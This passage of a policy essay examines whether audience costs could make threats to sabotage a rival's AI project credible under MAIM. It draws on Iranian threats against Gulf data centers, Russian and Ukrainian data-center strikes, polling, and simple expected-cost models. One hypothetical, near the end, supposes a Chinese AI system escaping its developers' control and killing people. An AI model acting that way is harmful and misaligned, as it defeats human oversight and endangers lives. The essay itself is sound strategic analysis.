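An unlikely penalty can still matter if it is severe enough. An elected leader who loses office can usually retire safely, while a dictator who falls may lose his freedom or his life. Suppose that a retreat raises an elected leader's risk of losing office by 30 percentage points and a dictator's by only 3. If losing office would be ten times as bad for the dictator, both face the same expected penalty. Weeks's argument is about how likely punishment is, so it may underestimate what a secure-looking autocrat has to fear.

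Weiss's protesters are another potential audience, and they do not need the cooperation of anyone in the Politburo. A leader who has weakened his colleagues may even be more exposed to public anger, since he cannot plausibly blame them for a humiliation. But he may also be better able to prevent protests, and public anger could bind him only if he first let it build. He seems unlikely to do that after working so hard to escape control by others.

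A dominant leader's threats may also be believable without any audience, because he has less to lose by carrying them out. This is the other side of the view that Schultz tested, in which elections give leaders more to lose by starting a war. Suppose a dictator would lose only 4.5 by striking a rival's AI project, since no voter can punish him for the casualties. He would lose 5 by retreating, 4 from living with the project and 1 in audience costs, so he strikes. An elected leader might lose 8 by striking, the usual 6 plus 2 at home for starting a war. He would lose 7 by retreating, 4 from living with the project and 3 in audience costs, so he retreats, even though his audience cost is three times the dictator's.

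## Public threats already made against data centers

In a CNN interview broadcast on November 30, 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that if President Trump restarted the war with Iran, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers." He added that the American capital market would collapse and every family in the country would lose wealth (Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). Rezaei meant American-linked sites in the Middle East, where many American companies have AI facilities (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

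This was a government's public threat against AI facilities, but Rezaei made it to prevent an attack on Iran, and he chose data centers because Americans had invested so much in them. A government following MAIM would make such a threat to stop a rival from building more capable AI. Russia and Ukraine also attacked each other's data centers in 2026 as part of a war. These cases therefore can't show whether a threat would make a rival halt an AI project, but they can show whether anyone believed such threats and whether domestic politics had anything to do with it.

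### Iran's strikes and warnings

Iran had already attacked data centers by the time Rezaei spoke. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and in March Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's cloud-computing data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the attacks damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had restored their operations elsewhere.

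Landymore describes these as non-AI data centers, which may be why Rezaei said "also" in November. But Iran had already threatened an AI facility in the spring. The target was Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*. The Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, also published a list of possible targets. The list included the cloud infrastructure of Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle in Israel and some Gulf states, according to Wen (2026) in *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*, an article in China's Global Times.

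Rezaei issued his first warning in October, when peace talks were going badly. Iran and the United States had signed a memorandum in June that collapsed within days, and Washington had rejected a new Iranian proposal in September. In an Associated Press report of October 11, published by Fortune as *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026), Rezaei called the latest American response "insufficient". He threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting broke out again.

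Other outlets described the trigger differently. The next day, Iran's English-language state broadcaster ran an interview with him under the headline *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (PressTV, 2026). The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta covered that interview in *Дата-центры под прицелом* (2026), which described the trigger as a resumption of American bombing and valued the threatened infrastructure at two trillion dollars.

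A large American air campaign, the most important case, would clearly meet any of these descriptions. It was less clear whether anything smaller would. Attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz were already increasing in October, and in November Rezaei said Iran was preparing to break an American naval blockade. Meanwhile, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was seeking American approval for a new attack on Iran. He said Israel could act alone but wanted American help in defending itself against retaliation. Rezaei's reported words leave it unclear whether an Israeli attack with American help would count as the United States restarting the war. He also did not say which data centers Iran would hit, or how soon.

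As of December 5, the United States had not resumed the war, but Rezaei's November interview cannot explain its original decision to wait. On November 29, the day before the interview was broadcast, Trump told the news site Axios that nobody should attack Iran again until Israel had formed a stable government. The October warning may have influenced him, though he gave a different reason. His statement also reveals little about his plans. According to Axios, which Wen cites, Trump claimed to be undecided the day before the February attack, when he had already ordered it.

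Trump could comply with Rezaei's demand by doing nothing and give any explanation he liked, which makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to know whether Iran's warning worked. A leader who shut down an AI project under threat would find it much harder to hide the concession.

### Why Iran's threat is believable

An audience cost would require somebody in Iran to punish its leaders for leaving the data centers alone after a new American attack. Rezaei is a senior official, not the country's ruler, and the people most likely to punish its leaders are other officials and commanders of the Revolutionary Guard, which he once led. Weeks's conditions require that these people be able and willing to do so and that Washington expect it, but the reports of Rezaei's threats contain no evidence that any of these conditions were met.

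Rezaei acknowledged rising prices and a currency crisis, but said that Iranians knew the United States was responsible for both and would never choose to yield. Beijing similarly claims that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, and any government that wanted to look unwilling to compromise could say the same. Rezaei was also talking about yielding to American pressure in general. Iranians who wanted revenge for a bombing might be just as satisfied with an attack on an American air base, so their leaders could leave the data centers alone without seeming to retreat.

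Rezaei's choice of outlets also suggests that he was speaking mainly to foreigners, since CNN and PressTV both broadcast to them in English. But Iran's state news agency carried his October threat, and Iranian media published parts of the November interview, so Iranians could have learned of both.

A simpler explanation is that Iran would want to retaliate anyway, which makes its threat the more believable of Schelling's two kinds. The leader in the running example will strike only if his audience cost is above 2. A leader whose country is already under attack has more reason to strike, because hitting a data center adds less to the danger he faces and might persuade the attacker to stop. If he expects to lose 6 by holding back and 5 by striking, he will strike even with no audience cost.

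The March attacks also made the threat more believable, since they proved that Iranian drones could reach data centers in the Gulf and that Iran would use them. The UAE's behavior fits this explanation. In September, a month before Rezaei's first warning, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the Stargate campus because of the Iranian attacks. According to Wen's summary, it was considering several dispersed data centers instead of a single campus, with stronger air defenses and underground protection. Iran had already threatened the campus by then, so those threats may have contributed. But the attacks alone gave the UAE ample reason to change its plans, whatever it thought of Iranian politics.

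Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that Rezaei's warning should be taken seriously. He thought it was directed at Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington, and was meant to make the Gulf governments urge the United States not to attack. If he is right, the threat has force because those governments fear for their investments, and it matters little whether Iranians would punish their leaders for an empty threat.

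Washington could believe that Iran would carry out the threat and still doubt Rezaei's prediction of a crisis worse than the one that followed the Wall Street crash of 1929. TechSpot counts around 115 data centers in the six Gulf states and expects that a sustained attack on them would harm regional economies but not bring down the American one.

Some Americans responded to the threat with jokes. The celebrity news site TMZ shared a clip of the interview on social media, and people replied with the addresses of data centers near their homes and invited Iran to hit those instead. One asked whether Rezaei was planning to run for office in the United States in 2028. TMZ's article, *Iran's Security Chief Threatens To Attack A.I. Data Centers* (TMZ, 2026), wrongly placed the threatened facilities in the United States. The replies do not measure American opinion, because they came from people who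 chose to respond to a viral post, most of whom were joking.

Election results are better evidence that many Americans dislike data centers. Landymore reports that in the November midterms, voters supported 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them. But people who vote against a data center near their home may still be furious if a foreign government bombs one.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russian forces stepped up their attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield. Ukraine began hitting Russian data centers in October. The table lists some of the main strikes.

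| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Data center | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged, but services continued from backup sites |
| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down, interrupting several television channels |
| September 29–30 | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv | Hit, according to Russia's Defense Ministry |
| October 7–8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Caught fire and shut down completely |
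| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Partly disabled |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Shut down completely |
| October 12–16 | Ukraine | Sberbank | Hit while under construction |

The Russian government seems to have explained its strikes only after they began. On September 26, its Defense Ministry justified them by saying that the facilities handled intelligence for Ukraine's military. A day later it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry used the same joke in a statement about strikes on two more operators. The ministry made no demand that Ukraine could meet to stop the attacks, so Russian leaders had no conditional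 threat to back down from and faced no audience cost.

Ukraine's leaders at first talked mostly about defense. On September 25, President Volodymyr Zelensky called for urgent protection of data centers (Khanas, *Удары РФ по дата-центрам в Украине*, 2026). In an evening address soon afterward, he said that Russia wanted to leave Ukrainians without internet and that Ukraine was preparing a response to each of Russia's plans. The passages quoted in Skuratov's *Зеленський попередив про російські удари по дата-центрах і планах Путіна на 2027-й* (2026) contain no threat to hit Russian data centers, although a listener in Moscow might have heard a hint of one. Zelensky could have made such a threat elsewhere or in private.

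Russian forces had struck at least eight major data centers in Kyiv before Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data center in Sasovo, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). The Sasovo attack was the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the invasion of 2022. Zelensky announced a policy only after that attack, telling journalists on October 8 that "we always respond in kind" and that Ukraine would keep retaliating for strikes on its data centers.

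The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir followed a public threat. That threat had a clearer trigger than Rezaei's, because Russia could easily tell whether it was hitting Ukrainian data centers. Zelensky called one of the later strikes a "mirror response", according to 24 Kanal's *Зеркальный ответ*.

His words probably did not make those strikes more likely. Ukraine had already hit one Yandex data center, and the next attack came only a day after he spoke, so the military had probably already planned it. The strikes also fit a wider campaign, since Ukraine had for months been attacking infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on (Benson 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*).

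As an elected president, Zelensky answers to a public that might have resented restraint. But people under daily bombardment could have demanded retaliation even without his promise, in which case the promise added little to the pressure on him. It also left him some room to hold back. Hyatt (2026), in *'We always respond in kind'*, reports that Zelensky said the same day that Ukraine would never retaliate against children, after Russian attacks had killed several. Ukrainians therefore already knew that "in kind" had limits, and he could have cited other limits.

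No public evidence suggests that Zelensky felt bound by his threat or that Moscow thought he was, and the same is true of Rezaei and Washington. Such evidence would be hard to find so soon, since historians of the Berlin and Cuban crises relied on private records that governments released much later. For now, the earlier strikes explain why anyone would believe either man's threats, and nothing in the reports confirms that the prospect of domestic punishment made them more credible.

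Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers came closest to an attack on a rival's AI program. The Sasovo site reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. Euronews headlined its report *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*, and Russia cannot easily replace the supercomputers' American-designed chips. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the strikes will probably have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia is as much as three to five years behind the leaders. Zelensky described the strikes as retaliation and did not offer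 to spare the data centers if Yandex stopped training models.

Ukraine carried out these attacks even though Russia has nuclear weapons, but that does little to make American or Chinese threats against each other's data centers more believable. Russia and Ukraine were in the fifth year of a full-scale war, and Ukrainian drones were already hitting Russian oil refineries, so attacking a data center added little to the risk of escalation. The United States and China are not at war, and such an attack could start one.

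## Whether American or Chinese leaders could bind themselves over AI

An American president who wanted voters to hold him to a threat against a Chinese AI project would have to make it specific. If he said only that the United States would not let China build a dangerous superintelligence, he would not have specified what would trigger a response or what the response would be, so almost nothing he did afterward would clearly break his word. He could instead say that American missiles will destroy a particular data center's power supply if it is still training a new model on March 1. Because this threat includes a trigger, an action and a deadline, anyone who knew what the data center was doing could judge by March 2 whether he had kept his word.

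Trager and Vavreck found a larger penalty for retreating when the president had named the threatened action. They did not vary the trigger or the deadline, and their scenario was about an invasion. We can therefore only infer that a precise trigger would also raise the penalty for an empty threat over AI.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists public commitments that leaders would suffer politically for abandoning as one way to make a limited threat believable. He thinks an explicit red line can also help, but it shows a rival how far it can safely go. He also notes that leaders dislike limiting their options, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. That record gives Beijing reason to expect another retreat. It also suggests that the political penalty for retreating was not enough to stop those leaders.

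### Triggers that voters could recognize

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that no event in AI development is as unmistakable as a large nuclear attack. The table lists some triggers a president might name, what voters could see of each, and what he could say if he wanted to back out.

| Trigger | What voters could see | What the president could say |
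|---|---|---|
| China builds "AGI" or "superintelligence" | Announcements, and experts who disagree about them | The system does not meet the definition |
| AI systems do AI research without people | Almost nothing, because it happens inside a laboratory | People are still in charge |
| A model gains a dangerous skill, such as expert-level virology | Test results, if China publishes them | The tests are unreliable |
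| A training run exceeds a set size | The data center, but not what its chips are doing | The chips are serving ordinary customers |
| China builds a data center or chip factory above a set size | The building, in satellite photographs | The building is not dangerous yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would do little to deter anyone. They would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research without people, and they cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this line comes too late and is too unclear. Very little time might pass between AI that writes software by itself, which MAIM would allow, and AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Developers can add to a model's abilities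 after training ends, and even they cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, while voters in another country would know far less.

MIRI suggests earlier red lines that outsiders can monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Audience costs would work much better with these lines, since newspapers could print a photograph of the forbidden building. But a country would cross them long before the danger arose, so the president would have to persuade voters to risk war over a building much like the ones American companies are constructing at home.

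The building might also matter less than he had said. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. Washington could also make the opposite mistake and take a stockpile of chips that China had bought for a national cloud-computing service as evidence of a race to superintelligence. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Mueller, doubts that outside observation alone could show whether a project was using its computing power for permitted purposes. A president who wanted to back down could cite any of these doubts, and in Levy and colleagues' experiment,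 a claim of new information removed the penalty for doing so.

Inspections would make it harder for leaders to excuse backing down from a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat requires a line that the government making it can already monitor. But if the two countries did agree to inspections, a government that turned inspectors away would probably have to do so openly, and voters could recognize the refusal as the trigger for the threat.

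### Secret sabotage and open strikes

A president has good reason to keep quiet about a cyberattack on a Chinese AI project both before and after it, because announcing which computers he planned to hack would help China protect them, and admitting the attack afterward would invite retaliation. But if he keeps quiet, voters cannot tell whether he carried out his threat or dropped it. He could hint at secret successes when he had done nothing, and he would get no credit if he really had sabotaged a training run.

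Voters might not notice even a successful operation, because sabotage may cause only a delay. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If sabotage delayed a Chinese project by three months and the project then continued, it would look to Americans much as if the president had backed down.

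Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage alone can deter a developer. That is plausible, but an audience cost requires voters to know what their own leader did. A threat of secret sabotage must therefore be credible for another reason, most likely that the target believes the threatener wants to carry it out anyway.

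Voters could easily check whether a president had carried out an openly threatened missile strike, just as the world could see that Iranian drones had hit data centers in the Gulf. But a missile strike is also the attack a president would most want to avoid. An openly declared cyberattack would be harder to check. The president could threaten to cut a data center's power and claim credit when the power went out, but China might deny that anything had happened.

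### What Americans want done about AI

In a September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share saying too quickly was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. In the same survey, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

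Two polls from June 2026 also suggest that many Americans care more about the burdens of AI at home than about the race with China. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) describes one by Noble Predictive Insights, in which 63 percent of Kamala Harris voters said that data centers were not worth the strain they cause and 19 percent said that competing with China mattered most. Trump voters split almost evenly, at 44 and 41 percent. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that in the other poll, 49 percent supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16 percent opposed one.

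These questions were about AI in the United States, and opinion can shift when a question mentions a foreign rival. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. Gallup also found that about four in ten thought AI-enabled attacks by foreign governments were very likely within two decades, and another 44 percent somewhat likely. A president could appeal to this fear, but people who want weapons to match China's do not necessarily want to attack China.

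*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment in which participants did decide whether to attack. The 42 participants came from a chat channel related to *LessWrong*, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. About half imagined being president and learning that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military. In the scenario, their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38 percent, or about eight people, authorized it. The participants were quite unlike the general public, and nobody in the scenario had made a threat beforehand.

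American opinion on Iran gives a rough idea of how willing the public is to support the use of force. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone too far*, only about a third supported airstrikes on military targets in Iran, and 62 percent opposed sending ground troops. Unless Americans came to believe that a Chinese project endangered their own lives, support for bombing China would probably be even lower, because China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

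### Would worried voters punish a retreat?

A president's threat to slow AI by destroying a foreign data center binds him only through people who would have accepted his doing nothing if he had not made the threat. People who wanted the data center destroyed would be angry if he backed down, but nearly as angry if he had never threatened it. Those who feared war more than AI would be glad he backed down.

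In an invented example, 30 of 100 voters want a strike and 45 oppose one, whatever the president has said. The other 25 care mainly whether he keeps his word, so if he threatens a strike and then retreats, the broken threat itself could lose him the approval of at most 25 voters. If a week of frightening news leads 15 of them to take a side on the strike itself, that maximum falls to 10. The example extends Chaudoin's finding about trade to war, where it may not hold.

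The president could also keep the support of many voters who worry that AI is moving too fast by dropping his threat in exchange for an agreement to limit both countries' training runs. Those voters would get what they wanted without a war.

President Trump has few supporters to lose on AI. According to AP-NORC, 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of it in September 2026. An empty threat cannot turn people against his AI policy if they already disapprove of it, though it could still damage his standing on foreign policy or his reputation for strength.

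### Lost office against nuclear war

In the running example, the audience cost had to exceed 2 to bind the leader when a strike cost 6. When nuclear danger raised the cost of a strike to 60, the audience cost had to exceed 56. Splitting the cost of a strike into two parts shows how much nuclear danger there can be before the audience cost no longer binds the leader.

Suppose that a strike costs the president 5 if it does not lead to nuclear war. Let *r* be the chance that it does, and *N* the harm that a nuclear war would add. If China defies him, he loses 5 + *rN* by striking and 4 + *a* by retreating, so he strikes only if

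*r* < (*a* − 1) / *N*.

Suppose that losing office would cost the president 10 and that a retreat raises his chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, so his audience cost is 3. If he thinks nuclear war is 100 times as bad as losing office, *N* is 1,000, and he keeps his threat only if the chance of nuclear war is below 0.2 percent. The table shows how this limit changes for a more frightened or more selfish president.

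| How much a retreat raises his chance of losing office | Nuclear war is 100 times as bad as losing office | Nuclear war is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 points | 0.9% | 9% |

Even a president who is certain to lose office by retreating, and to keep it by standing firm, will retreat if he thinks standing firm carries a one percent chance of nuclear war and considers such a war 100 times as bad as losing office. Only a president who values his job very highly compared with the lives of his citizens would accept a much higher risk of war.

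China could also deliberately raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation. A state with weaker conventional forces can still outbid its opponent if it cares more about the outcome. Beijing could answer an American ultimatum by putting its nuclear forces on alert, and would need only to convince the president that the risk was higher than he would accept. A president with a large audience cost cares more about winning and would accept a little more risk. Fearon's chapter is about nuclear weapons rather than audience costs, so applying it here is an inference.

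### The best case for a binding threat

An audience cost is most likely to bind a president if the public is already frightened. Suppose that a Chinese AI system has escaped its developers' control and killed people. The president faces a close election, he has publicly named one remote data center and a date, and the opposition has endorsed his ultimatum. Because of the disaster, he would now lose 5.5 rather than 4 by letting the project continue. If he would still lose 6 by striking, an audience cost of just over 0.5 would bind him, whereas before the disaster it had to exceed 2, so a modest loss of votes might be enough.

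Two pieces of evidence support this case, though both come from other kinds of crisis. Trager and Vavreck's respondents preferred a lost war to a retreat, but the war described to them did no damage to the United States. Kennedy could not easily ignore his own warning over Cuba, even though acting on it carried a real risk of nuclear war. But he chose a blockade over an air strike, and a president today could also choose a milder response than a missile strike.

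In this scenario, the public's fear gives the president most of his reason to strike. If the harm of living with the project rose a little further, to just above 6, he would strike even if he had never made a threat. An audience cost can change his decision only while striking looks slightly worse to him than doing nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who advocate MAIM, argue that a bid for superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that once security officials understand this, governments will have little trouble justifying sabotage at home. Their case does not depend on voters disliking broken promises. They add that norms can change quickly, since Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

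Wildeford and Delaney are more doubtful. They argue that people now see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous, and that a government would have to be very confident of the danger to reverse that judgment. They also expect a rival could deter an attack on its data centers by threatening to escalate. This disagreement is about how leaders will weigh a rival's AI against the risk of war, and an audience cost would settle the matter only if leaders judged the two dangers nearly equal.

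### A Chinese threat against an American project

China's leader could see more easily than an American president whether a rival had crossed his line. American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, according to AI Frontiers, and American companies advertise their new models and data centers. But AI Frontiers also counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them spread over several sites. A threat against one laboratory would achieve little, so China's leader would have to demand that Washington restrain them all.

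The attack that the Chinese public could most easily see would be even more dangerous for China's leader than for an American president. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles at the United States, Americans seemingly could not tell that the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. Even a cyberattack carries some nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Both facts raise *r*, and therefore the audience cost that China's leader would need.

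The Chinese leader's audience cost is hard to estimate. Chinese citizens disapproved of empty threats in Li and Chen's survey, but they cannot vote him out, and the officials who could remove him may not dare to try.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analyzed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, that asked about six military uses of AI. People who saw more benefits in AI were more supportive of these uses, as were people with hawkish views. People who saw more risks were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that some people may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary.

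If so, a public that fears AI does not always want restraint, and fear of American AI might make some Chinese citizens more willing to use force. That goes well beyond the evidence, though, because the survey asked about using AI in war, not about attacking another country's AI, and the overall pattern may not hold within China.

China's leader may not want to make the threat. Mueller suggests that Beijing might let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what research it can and count on using the technology better. A strike would interrupt the work China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, which would make American success less alarming. If any of this is right, a leader would gain little by staking his reputation on stopping an American project.

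American opinion might help such a threat succeed. A president whose public already thinks AI is moving too fast could slow it down without much protest. Delaney points out that the president could say he was acting on his own safety concerns, so the slowdown need not look like a concession. President Trump would find this harder because, as Ortutay and Sanders report, he has opposed slowing AI, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Wildeford and Delaney also warn that opponents could portray any settlement under threat as weakness and surrender to blackmail. A private Chinese warning would leave a president much more room to present the slowdown as his own idea.

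He might instead bind himself to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Audience costs would support this promise far better than a threat to strike first, because voters would know that Chinese missiles had hit an American data center, and many would demand a response even without the promise. The public commitment might add enough pressure to remove any doubt that he would order a limited response. It would probably add little to the credibility of a nuclear one, because he would still fear nuclear war much more than losing votes.

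### Promises of restraint

A leader can also stake his reputation on a promise to leave another country alone. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied the idea of tying hands to AI before the debate over MAIM began. Its examples include official statements of AI policy, votes in international bodies, and public commitments to test AI models. Governments and companies would use these mainly to make their intentions clear and avoid dangerous misunderstandings. The report's idea of tying hands is broader than audience costs because it includes any political, reputational or financial loss from breaking a commitment.

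*Demonstrating Restraint* considers the harder case of a country that may soon be able to dominate its rivals. If China fears that American AI will end its independence, it may attack before the AI is ready. To prevent this, the United States could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. The vow would bind a president if he would lose more at home by breaking it than he could gain by dominating China.

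This is the lock-in inequality again, with the gain from domination in place of the cost of war, and it is just as hard to satisfy. A president who valued domination at 50 would not give it up to avoid an audience cost of 3. He could make the vow, wait until his AI was ready and then break it. Even if he made the vow sincerely, China would have to worry about his successors, or about how so much power might change him.

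American voters may not want to enforce such a promise either. *Demonstrating Restraint* casts doubt on whether they would punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. The experiments on broken promises to stay out of a conflict have had mixed results on whether voters mind, though *Demonstrating Restraint* also cites one by Takei in which audience costs made assurances more credible. Foreign governments might be no better at enforcing the promise, because a country that dominated them would have little reason to care what they thought.

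The promise could still do some good, because China's leaders would probably be unsure of the danger. They might doubt that AI could make any country dominant, that the United States was close to that point, or that it would use its power against them. Suppose they think the first is 50 percent likely, the second is 50 percent likely if the first is true, and the third is 60 percent likely if both are true. Their estimated chance of being crushed is then 15 percent. If an American promise lowered the third figure to 40 percent, that chance would fall to 10 percent. A Chinese government that would risk war only above 12 percent would then not risk it, even though it still placed little trust in the promise.

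Spending money up front would be less reassuring, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack and would pay just as much to look harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a more promising option is a deposit that the United States would recover if it kept its word and forfeit if it did not. That penalty would apply even if American voters did not care about a promise to China. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and governments have almost no experience with such an arrangement.
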